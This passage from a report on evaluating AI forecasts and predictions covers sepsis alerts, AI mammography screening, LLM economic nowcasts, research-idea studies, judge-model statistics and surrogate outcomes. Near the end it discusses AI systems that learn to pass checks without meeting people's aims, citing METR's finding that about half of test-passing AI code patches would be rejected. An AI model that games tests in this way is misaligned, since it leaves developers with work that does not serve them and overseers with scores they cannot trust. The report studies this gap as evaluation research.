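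Wong and colleagues checked Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

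Even this result may have been too favourable. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. Once these actions are in the patient's record, a model that uses the record can raise its risk score because the doctor already suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the Epic model on a later set of Michigan patients. The model ranked patients correctly 62% of the time when they counted predictions up to the moment a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but it did no better than chance when they counted only predictions from before doctors had recognised the illness.

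This is a form of leakage, because the doctor's suspicion reveals the outcome before the official diagnosis. A live test does not prevent it, because the leak occurs in the patient's record as events unfold. The evaluator has to count only predictions made while a warning would still give the staff new information.

A useful warning can look like a false alarm. Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing what happens to patients with and without the AI system instead of checking each prediction. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening, with over 100,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read most scans, as usual. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

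Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. As described earlier, a test may never count a tumour that both the doctor and the AI tool miss. Because this trial counts interval cancers, such a tumour counts against the screening method when it causes symptoms.

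| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and did, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Because the organisers set the 20% margin in advance, the result is better evidence of parity than the non-significant differences on ForecastBench.

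The larger share of cancers found at screening is harder to interpret. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and finding more of them raises this share without benefiting anyone. The 76 extra cancers found in the AI group could include some of these. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would show whether the extra detections helped patients, but that would take many more years and far more women. Even the results on interval cancers were not reported until January 2026, nearly five years after the trial began.

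### Nowcasts of the US economy

Government agencies publish figures for inflation, employment and output weeks after the period they cover. A nowcast is an estimate of such a figure before its release. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a live test in which four language models with web search made hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators until each release. The releases ran from December 2025 to early May 2026.

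The test meets several of the conditions on an outcome unusually well. The figure had not been published when the models made their nowcasts, a statistical agency produced it by its own rules, and the period it covered was usually over, so no prediction could change what happened in it. To check that the deadline mattered, the researchers let a model continue for five days after a release, and its nowcasts moved straight to the official number.

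Zhao and colleagues compared the models' nowcasts with several from regional Federal Reserve banks and with the median estimate of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. The economists give their estimates during the last week before the release, while each model's main score uses its final nowcast, so the models had slightly newer information. For example, GPT-5 raised its nowcast of March inflation from about 2.7% to 3% on 8 April, two days before the release, within hours of a report on petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting. They also looked for signs that the models copied the economists, and found none.

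The main score does not measure the distance between a nowcast and the official figure. It measures how well the nowcast predicts the movement of share prices just after the release:

1. Calculate the surprise, which is the released figure minus the economists' median, divided by the usual size of such surprises.
2. Estimate from past data how far share prices move for a surprise of one unit. Call this β.
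3. Multiply β by the surprise that the model's nowcast implies. This is the model's predicted price movement.
4. Add up the squared errors of these predictions over all releases (M), and do the same for a prediction of no movement (C), which is what the economists' median implies.
5. The score is (C − M)/(C + M), so a model that does as well as the economists scores 0.

Suppose β for inflation is −0.4%, the figure is one unit above the median, and share prices fall by 0.5%. A model that forecast exactly this figure predicts a fall of 0.4% and scores (0.25 − 0.01)/(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.92. A model that forecast a figure one unit below the median scores −0.53.

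GPT-5 scored +0.004, tying with the economists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models scored below zero. The smaller Qwen model did no better than a simple statistical method that extends each indicator's past values. The models did well on production and housing, perhaps because more frequent data on these come out before the release. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

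This score usefully gives more weight to important releases, but it also adds a lot of noise. Even a model that predicted every official figure exactly could not predict share price movements that have other causes. If surprises explain a share R² of the variation in prices, such a model would score about R²/(2 − R²), which is only 0.05 when R² is 10%. A score near zero could therefore come from an excellent nowcaster or a mediocre one, so the evaluator also needs to look at the model's errors in predicting the official figures. The researchers report those errors but do not use them for their main ranking.

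A second score records the profit from betting one dollar an hour, at Polymarket's prices, on the range that contains the model's latest nowcast. Three of the four models earned more on economic growth than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast would have, though less than the New York Fed's. On inflation, the Cleveland Fed and the economists beat every model. These results are weak evidence because a single release decides all the bets on it. GPT-5, for example, placed 1,423 bets on one growth figure. The whole study produced hundreds of thousands of nowcasts but covered only about 80 releases.

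In July and August 2026, the same researchers compared three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain version scored −0.080, a version with a financial data tool scored −0.055, and a team of agents that researched and checked each estimate scored +0.020. The surprises predicted by the agent team averaged 0.26 units, compared with 0.97 for the plain version and 0.62 for the actual surprises. The agent team predicted the direction of the surprise correctly 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the plain version.

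Predicting smaller surprises is sensible for a forecaster who is often wrong about direction. If every actual surprise has size s, and a forecaster predicts surprises of size a and gets a share h of the directions right, the expected squared error is

s² + a² − 2as(2h − 1).

Predicting no surprise gives a squared error of s², so the forecaster does better only if a is less than 2s(2h − 1). For s = 0.62 and h = 0.54, that limit is 0.10, and the team's average of 0.26 is above it. The team must therefore have been right more often on the larger or more heavily weighted surprises, or share prices happened to move in its favour. Two months of releases is too little data to tell which explanation is correct.

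### AI research ideas before and after execution

Language models can write research proposals in minutes, but finding out whether a proposal is good takes months. In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated proposals by an AI system as more novel than proposals by human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether those ratings would hold after researchers carried out the proposals.

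Each of 43 recruited researchers received a randomly assigned proposal. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the proposals, and human experts wrote the other 19. All the proposals concerned new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers. The table gives average scores out of 10.

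| | Human idea, before | AI idea, before | Human idea, after | AI idea, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but none of these differences was significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

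That last finding partly restates the AI ideas' early lead. Their excitement score fell 1.84 points more than the human ideas' score, but 1.25 of those points were their lead before the experiments and 0.59 were their deficit afterwards. The study is therefore good evidence that the early ratings were misleading, but it does not establish that human ideas are better. Si and colleagues found significant differences after execution when they treated all 181 reviews as independent. The reviews were not independent, because four or five reviewers judged each paper and all of them mark it down if the experiment fails. Judging by the published p-values, a study would need roughly twice as many projects to have a good chance of confirming a difference of this size.

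The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the rating was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some AI proposals also included expensive studies with human participants, and in six cases the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

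People working on AI ideas spent 17% less time on them than the other group, although reviewers rated both groups' code equally. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, but only one gave the idea as the reason, saying it was too vague to carry out. The final scores are reviewers' opinions, so they are still labels, but they are better than the early ratings because the reviewers had experimental results to consider.

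Newer systems may produce better ideas, but few studies carry the ideas out. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), for example, compares the range of AI ideas with the range in published papers. This can show whether AI systems favour certain kinds of research, but not whether their ideas work. Epoch's test with a training method the models had not seen comes closer to testing that, because the agents had to run their own experiments. There too, the write-ups looked better than the results.

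### Predicting unpublished experiments

A model that could predict experimental results would help researchers choose which ideas to try. Because published results may be in a model's training data, some researchers have tested whether models can predict unpublished results.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. A typical experiment compared the opinions of participants who had read a message with those of participants who had not. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for the experiments that were unpublished at its training cutoff, so memory of the results cannot explain its success.

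GPT-4 also tended to overestimate effects. Boltz-2 had a similar weakness with drug potency, ranking compounds well but getting the absolute values wrong. Predictions like GPT-4's can help a researcher choose the most promising of several messages, but not decide how many participants the experiment needs. GPT-4's success may also depend on the subject, because its training data includes a great deal about how people respond to messages, and an unpublished survey can closely resemble many published ones.

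Results in AI research seem harder to predict. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models two competing research ideas and asked which would score higher on standard benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on past results and let it search for papers. It picked correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs published after its cutoff. On language-processing ideas it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts. Leading models without this training did no better than guessing.

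The trained system was right 64% of the time on unpublished ideas, some of them written by AI. This set was much smaller than the main one and may have been harder, so the drop from 77% does not prove that the main result was inflated. But authors usually write up a method because it worked, and they may describe it with more care than its rival. Untested ideas lack these features, so the 64% is the safer guide to how the system would do on new proposals.

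### Why some fields correct their models faster

| | Wait for the outcome | Outcomes available | Effect of acting on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 12 hours to 5 days | About 30 named storms in 2026, with forecasts every 6 hours | None on the storm |
| Sepsis | Hours to days | Thousands of cases at one hospital | Treatment can prevent the outcome |
| Breast screening | About 2 years for interval cancers | 175 interval cancers among over 100,000 women | Earlier treatment changes the outcome |
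| Economic releases | Days to weeks | About 15 a month | None on a period that is over |
| Research ideas | Months | 43 projects in the largest study of its kind | Someone must act on the idea to get any outcome |

Weather forecasters can correct a model quickly because outcomes arrive soon, there are many of them, and the forecasts don't affect the weather. In 2025, for example, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well but underestimated storm winds so badly that it did worse than past averages. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a fix the centre had introduced by August 2026, in which a second model learns the first one's typical errors and adjusts its forecasts. In a backtest on 2025 storms that were not in its training data, the correction cut the error in wind speed by a factor of three, according to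 Local 10. It does not yet cover the sets of forecasts that professionals prefer to single forecasts.

The NHC also uses a method that combines several models, gives more weight to those with better records and corrects their usual biases. In early September 2026 it forecast wind speed most accurately, ahead of both DeepMind and the NHC's own forecasters. The method works because every model predicts the same storms and the NHC scores them all by the same rules on the same cases.

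The Epic sepsis model was in hundreds of hospitals before outsiders published a large test of it, even though sepsis outcomes are known nearly as quickly as hurricane outcomes and are far more numerous. Testing was hard because each hospital keeps its own patient records, the model was proprietary, and no central body scored it against its competitors. Treatment also made the model's errors harder to see, because the model appeared to work when it flagged patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A hospital that checked its records would have found sepsis more often among flagged patients than among the rest, even if its doctors had learned nothing new from the alerts.

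Economists, by contrast, have too few outcomes, though these are public and a nowcast cannot alter a month that has ended. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a system that gets the direction of 54% of surprises right from one that guesses at random, an evaluator needs (2.80 × 0.5/0.04)² = 1,225 releases, by the formula for sample size. The 16 indicators produce about 184 a year, so even if every release were independent, the test would last between six and seven years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times before it ended.

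In research, each outcome takes someone over a hundred hours to produce, and the results are specific to one idea. A developer can learn something about predicting the next storm from a wrong forecast, but a failed prompting method may be little help in judging the next proposal. The AI system that wrote the ideas for Si and colleagues was out of date by the time they published their results.

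## What to do when outcomes are slow, costly or missing

An evaluator who can't get enough outcomes can combine a few outcomes with many model judgements, use an early outcome in place of a late one, look for contradictions, estimate accuracy from how often models agree, or argue from results in another field. These partial substitutes get weaker in roughly that order, because each depends more than the one before on assumptions that only outcomes could confirm.

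### A few outcomes and many model labels

Suppose a company has 10,400 answers from an AI system and wants to know what share of them are right. Checking an answer takes an expensive measurement, so the company checks a random 400. A language model then judges all 10,400. On the 400 checked answers, the results are:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right (280) | 268 | 12 |
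| Answer is wrong (120) | 52 | 68 |

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two sources. The judge's labels on the unchecked answers give a first estimate, and the checked answers show how far such an estimate is off:

estimate = judge's average on unchecked answers − (judge's average − true average on checked answers).

The judge accepts 80% of the checked answers, but only 70% of those checked are right, so its acceptance rate overstates accuracy by 10 points. If it accepts 78% of the unchecked answers, the corrected estimate of their accuracy is 68%.

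The 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(D/n + F/N) on either side of the estimate, where n and N are the numbers of checked and unchecked answers, F is the variance of the judge's labels, and D is the variance of the gap between label and outcome. For yes-or-no labels, D is the rate of disagreement minus the squared bias, as the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies. In the example, D is 0.16 − 0.10² = 0.15.

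| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 78% | ±0.8 points |
| Outcomes alone | 70% | ±4.5 points |
| Both combined | 68% | ±3.9 points |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's bias. The combined estimate is about as precise as an estimate from 535 outcomes without the judge.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on six research questions for which they had all the real labels. In every case, treating the predictions as if they were measurements gave an interval that missed the true value. The table shows how many real labels each method needed to establish a finding, for example that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms.

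| Subject | Real labels alone | With predictions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure (AlphaFold) | 799 | 316 | 2.5 |
| Spiral galaxies | 449 | 189 | 2.4 |
| Deforestation | 35 | 21 | 1.7 |
| Income | 282 | 177 | 1.6 |
| Health insurance | 6,653 | 5,569 | 1.2 |
| Gene expression | 900 | 764 | 1.2 |

If the predictions are poor, the combined interval can be wider than the one from real labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by giving less informative predictions less weight. In the example, the best weight would make the 400 outcomes as informative as about 610. But the weight must be estimated from the same few outcomes, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that with too few of them, the method does worse than ignoring the predictions. To avoid this with normally distributed data, the correlation between predictions and outcomes must be at least 1/√(n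 − 2), which is 0.10 for 102 outcomes and 0.35 for 10.

The combined estimate is valid however bad the judge is, as long as the checked cases are a random sample of the cases the company cares about. Slow outcomes often break this condition, because the first ones to arrive are not a random sample. If a system forecasts whether various events will happen by 2030, every outcome known by 2027 is likely to be a "yes". The method also estimates only an average, so it cannot show which unchecked answers are right.

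### How much a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any such method can achieve for right-or-wrong scores. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores, a set of outcomes can become worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many, even with unlimited judge labels. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses randomly sampled outcomes. In the example ρ is 0.6, so the 400 outcomes can never be worth more than 625.

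Their main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers. Such a judge can at most halve the number of outcomes the evaluator needs.

A judge that usually agrees with the truth may still save no work. Suppose a system gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, which makes the outcomes as informative as 1.8 times as many would be without the judge. At worst, the judge accepts everything, so it is right 90% of the time but its verdicts contain no information.

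To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 2 points, an evaluator needs roughly 860 outcomes. Adding a judge model no better than the system would still leave the evaluator needing at least 430. In practice, the savings are usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues found that a judge less than doubled the effective number of outcomes on a knowledge test and a chatbot comparison, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They also report that the gain in earlier studies was rarely above 50%.

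The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 4. The protein and galaxy results above exceed 2 without contradicting the theorem, because those predictions were used in place of measurements, not to grade a stronger model.

Using the judge's labels without correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, and system B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. B is more accurate, but with the judge's answers as the key, A scores 90% and B scores 85%, because a system is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the judge.

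### Early outcomes in place of late ones

Medical researchers use the term "surrogate" for an early outcome that people use to predict a later one. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* gives several cases in which a drug improved the surrogate but harmed patients.

Doctors hoped that drugs which suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths, and a large trial in the late 1980s tested this. Of the first 2,309 patients to try the drugs, 75% had fewer irregular beats. Only these patients entered the main part of the trial, where they were randomly assigned either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking either of two of the drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). These two drugs more than doubled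 the death rate, even though the stand-in, irregular heartbeats, had improved in every patient in the main part.

A stand-in is reliable if, once we know its value, knowing which treatment someone received would not help us predict the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) breaks this into two requirements. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the stand-in, and no hidden factor may influence both the stand-in and the late outcome. The heart drugs failed the first requirement, since they evidently affected survival in some other way. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adds that a hidden factor influencing both the choice of treatment and the late outcome also makes a stand-in unreliable, though random assignment prevents this.

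Online companies have much more experience with stand-ins, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most thought that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, the two-week and two-month results led to the same decision 95% of the time. The specialists also found that the simplest stand-in, an early measurement of the same quantity, is often hard to improve on.

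Some reversals take longer than two months to appear. Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted low-quality videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Sigerson and colleagues list pricing, aggressive attempts to raise revenue and changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are most common.

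The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. At Pinterest, the effect of notification badges on daily use shrank from 7% to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effect of extra advertising after a year could be more than double the effect at two months. A company that needs to know how large a benefit will be can't rely on the early result alone.

An evaluator might score two AI forecasters on one-month forecasts to choose one for ten-year forecasts. This is sound only if the short-range scores capture everything about the systems that matters at long range. A system that extends recent trends could score well at one month and badly at ten years, so the evaluator should first check, on older forecasts, whether the systems that scored better early on still scored better later.

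### Contradictions as evidence of error

An evaluator with no outcomes can still look for predictions that cannot all be right. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. These should add up to 100%. Whether or not the event happens, the average Brier score of the two forecasts will be 0.01 worse than if the system had said 60% and 40%, so the evaluator knows the forecasts are flawed without waiting for the event. But a system can pass this check and still be badly wrong, for example by answering 1% and 99% when the event is almost certain.

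Gorbett and colleagues use the pairs of opposite claims described earlier to work out how much error two models must share. In their example there are 100 pairs, and on 10 of them both models accept the false claim:

- On 6 of the 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the evaluator can see that each has contradicted itself.
- On the other 4 pairs, there is no such joint contradiction. If both models reject the true claim, for instance, they look just like two models that are right.

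The true rate of false agreement is 10%, and the evaluator can tell from the contradictions that it is at least 6%. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor. They also prove that no higher minimum can be guaranteed without further assumptions, and that the only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim. If both models did so on 95 of the 100 pairs, the evaluator could conclude only that the rate is between 6% and 95%.

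How much false agreement the floor reveals depends on the models. Models that tend to answer "yes" often contradict themselves, and the floor accounted for 71–98% of the false agreement in their written answers, depending on the dataset. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this tendency, the share was 30–78%. After this adjustment, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false on three of the datasets, but the floor was only 2–11%.

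Counting how often a model contradicts itself on pairs of opposite claims gives only a minimum error rate, so a low count is not evidence of accuracy. A model trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, however many mistakes it makes, so the check becomes less useful once developers train for it. The check also fails if both claims in a badly written pair are true, because the model is then right to accept both.

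Models' confidence can help to find the remaining errors. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two models both accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less sure model, starting with the least confident. In the top tenth of the ranking, 23% were false, compared with 10% overall. An evaluator who can check only a few claims could choose some from the top of the ranking, but would need a separate random sample to estimate accuracy, since the top claims are unusually likely to be wrong.

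### Accuracy estimated from agreement

With stronger assumptions, an evaluator can calculate models' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, make errors independently, do better than chance, and are equally accurate whichever answer is correct. For each model, let m = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. Then, for any two of the models, 2 × agreement rate − 1 equals the product of their m values.

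If models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For model 1,

m₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8,

which means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3, and nobody has needed an answer key.

The calculation fails if the models share errors. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions if their errors are independent, but so do two models that are each right 80% of the time if their errors correlate at 0.44, a realistic figure for language models. In the second case, an evaluator who assumed independence would report an error rate of 10% instead of 20%. Choosing models from different developers lowers the correlation, but not enough to justify assuming independence.

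Christina Baek and colleagues proposed a method in 2022, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, that does not assume independence. It estimates how well neural networks will do on a new kind of data:

1. Run many models on a familiar test set with known answers and on the new data without answers.
2. For each pair of models, plot their agreement on the new data against their agreement on the familiar set.
3. If the points lie close to a straight line (after a standard rescaling), use the same line to convert each model's accuracy on the familiar set into an estimate for the new data.

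The method works if accuracy follows the same line as agreement. If the line converts 90% agreement into 80%, for example, it must also convert 90% accuracy into 80%. Baek and colleagues found that this was often true of neural networks. They also found that when accuracy did not follow a line, agreement usually did not either, so an evaluator who finds no line in agreement has some warning that the method may fail.

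Errors that the models already share on the familiar set are harmless here, because they affect the line as well, but new shared errors are a danger. For example, the protein models described earlier tended to place allosteric drugs in the protein's main site. If a test set were full of such drugs, the predictions of models with this tendency would still agree while their accuracy fell sharply.

Later studies have mostly tested the older methods that assume independence. Gorbett and colleagues tried one from 1979, Dawid–Skene, on film reviews, and it underestimated false agreement for most pairs of models. Dawid–Skene also did slightly worse than a plain vote on the main test set Kohli used. These results aren't a direct test of the method by Baek and colleagues. But Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone can't separate shared error from quality, so any method of this kind, like the two-anchor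 method, depends on an assumption that comes from something other than the scores.

### From fields with answers to fields without them

When a field has no outcomes to check a system against, people often cite the system's record in another field. They argue that a system good at mathematics and short-range forecasts will probably also give good advice on strategy or long-range policy.

The argument for this is that whether a field's outcomes are available often has little to do with the reasoning the field requires. A forecast of a country's birth rate uses the same kind of evidence whether the target year is 2028 or 2050. General skills, such as finding relevant past cases and weighing conflicting reports, should help with both. Some results support this. The system that Wen and colleagues trained in 2025 to compare published research ideas also did better than chance on unpublished ones.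 The leading bots in the 2026 forecasting contests matched skilled people on a mixture of subjects, without a separate system for each.

The opposing argument is that developers train and select systems on what they can check. A system may therefore become good at passing checks that cover only part of what people want. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) found a similar problem in human review, where ratings of AI-generated research ideas fell after the ideas were tested in experiments.

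Software provides a direct test, because a program can pass automatic tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the reviewers' decisions. At that rate, a system that scored 60% on the benchmark would have produced acceptable solutions to about 30% of the problems.

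METR does not treat the gap between the agents' test scores and their usefulness as a fundamental limit on ability. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human developers they had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Even so, someone who judged the agents' usefulness from test scores alone would have overestimated it by a factor of two.

Gorbett and colleagues also measured carry-over. They trained a detector to recognise false claims that two models both accept. Within the dataset it was trained on, the detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time. When they trained it on four datasets and applied it to a fifth, the figure fell to about 64%, where guessing gives 50%. In 67 of 428 cases it did worse than guessing. Its performance ranged from clear success on film reviews to almost none on a set of common misconceptions.

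In these studies some skill carried over, but the amount was hard to predict. An evaluator can estimate it by treating fields that do have outcomes as if they had none:

1. Choose several fields with outcomes, including some where success is partly a matter of judgement.
2. Set one field aside and predict the system's score there from its scores in the others.
3. Compare the prediction with the actual score, and repeat for each field.
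4. Use the typical size of the misses as the least uncertainty to attach to a field without outcomes.

This is only the minimum uncertainty, because fields without outcomes may differ systematically from fields that have them. For example, developers have had no feedback from fields without outcomes, so nobody has had a chance to notice and correct a system's errors there.

### Outcomes that are decades away or never arrive

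The question of whether a new pension policy will have left people better off by 2060 has several parts, which an evaluator should treat differently. The number of people who join the scheme next year is an ordinary outcome. Incomes in 2060 are an outcome that arrives late. Nobody will ever observe what incomes would have been without the policy, although a government could introduce the scheme in randomly chosen regions first and compare them with the rest. What counts as "better off" is partly a value judgement that measurement can't settle.

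When an outcome won't be known for decades, the evaluator can score the same system on similar questions over several shorter periods. Suppose its skill against a simple baseline is 0.30 at one month, 0.20 at six months and 0.08 at two years. Those results give no reason to trust its predictions at 35 years. If its skill stayed at 0.30 throughout, the evaluator would have some reason for optimism, but would still be extrapolating from two years to 35.

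A long backtest would be better evidence, but it requires a system trained on nothing from the intervening years. Yan and colleagues trained models on dated text, and the oldest has a 2013 cutoff, so it could make 13-year forecasts for 2026. But those models are too weak to show what current systems can do. The backtest would also have few independent outcomes, because a single event such as a pandemic affects many forecasts over such a period.

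Early milestones can help if forecasters commit to them in advance. A system's forecast that the policy will succeed could include the levels of participation and savings to expect in 2028 and 2030 if the forecast is right, and the levels to expect if it is wrong. Reaching the milestones doesn't show that the policy will work, because they are only proxies for the final outcome, but missing them is a reason to revise the forecast.

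Sealing long-range forecasts now, together with the rules for judging them, also takes little effort. The system will be obsolete by the time the outcomes arrive, but people will at least learn whether its way of forecasting worked.

### What the available outcomes allow an evaluator to claim

"Many" in the table means enough independent outcomes to detect the smallest difference that matters, which can be well over a thousand when two forecasters are similarly accurate.

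| Outcomes available | What to do | What the evaluator may claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Score the system against a baseline | Its accuracy on cases like these, and whether it beats the baseline | Accuracy on cases unlike these |
| Few, chosen at random | Combine them with corrected model labels | Average accuracy, with a wider interval | Which unchecked predictions are right; small differences between systems |
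| Few, the first to arrive | Report them separately | Accuracy on cases that resolve early | Accuracy on the rest |
| None yet, but early stand-ins | Check in past cases whether the stand-in predicted the late outcome | Accuracy on the stand-in, and the likely direction of the late result if the link held in similar cases | The size of the late result; whether this case is an exception |
| None in this field, but many in similar ones | Set aside each of those fields in turn and predict its score from the others | A rough expectation, at least as uncertain as those predictions were | Whether the skill carries over to this field |
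| None at all | Look for contradictions and seal the predictions | A minimum amount of error | How accurate the system is, however many models agree with it |
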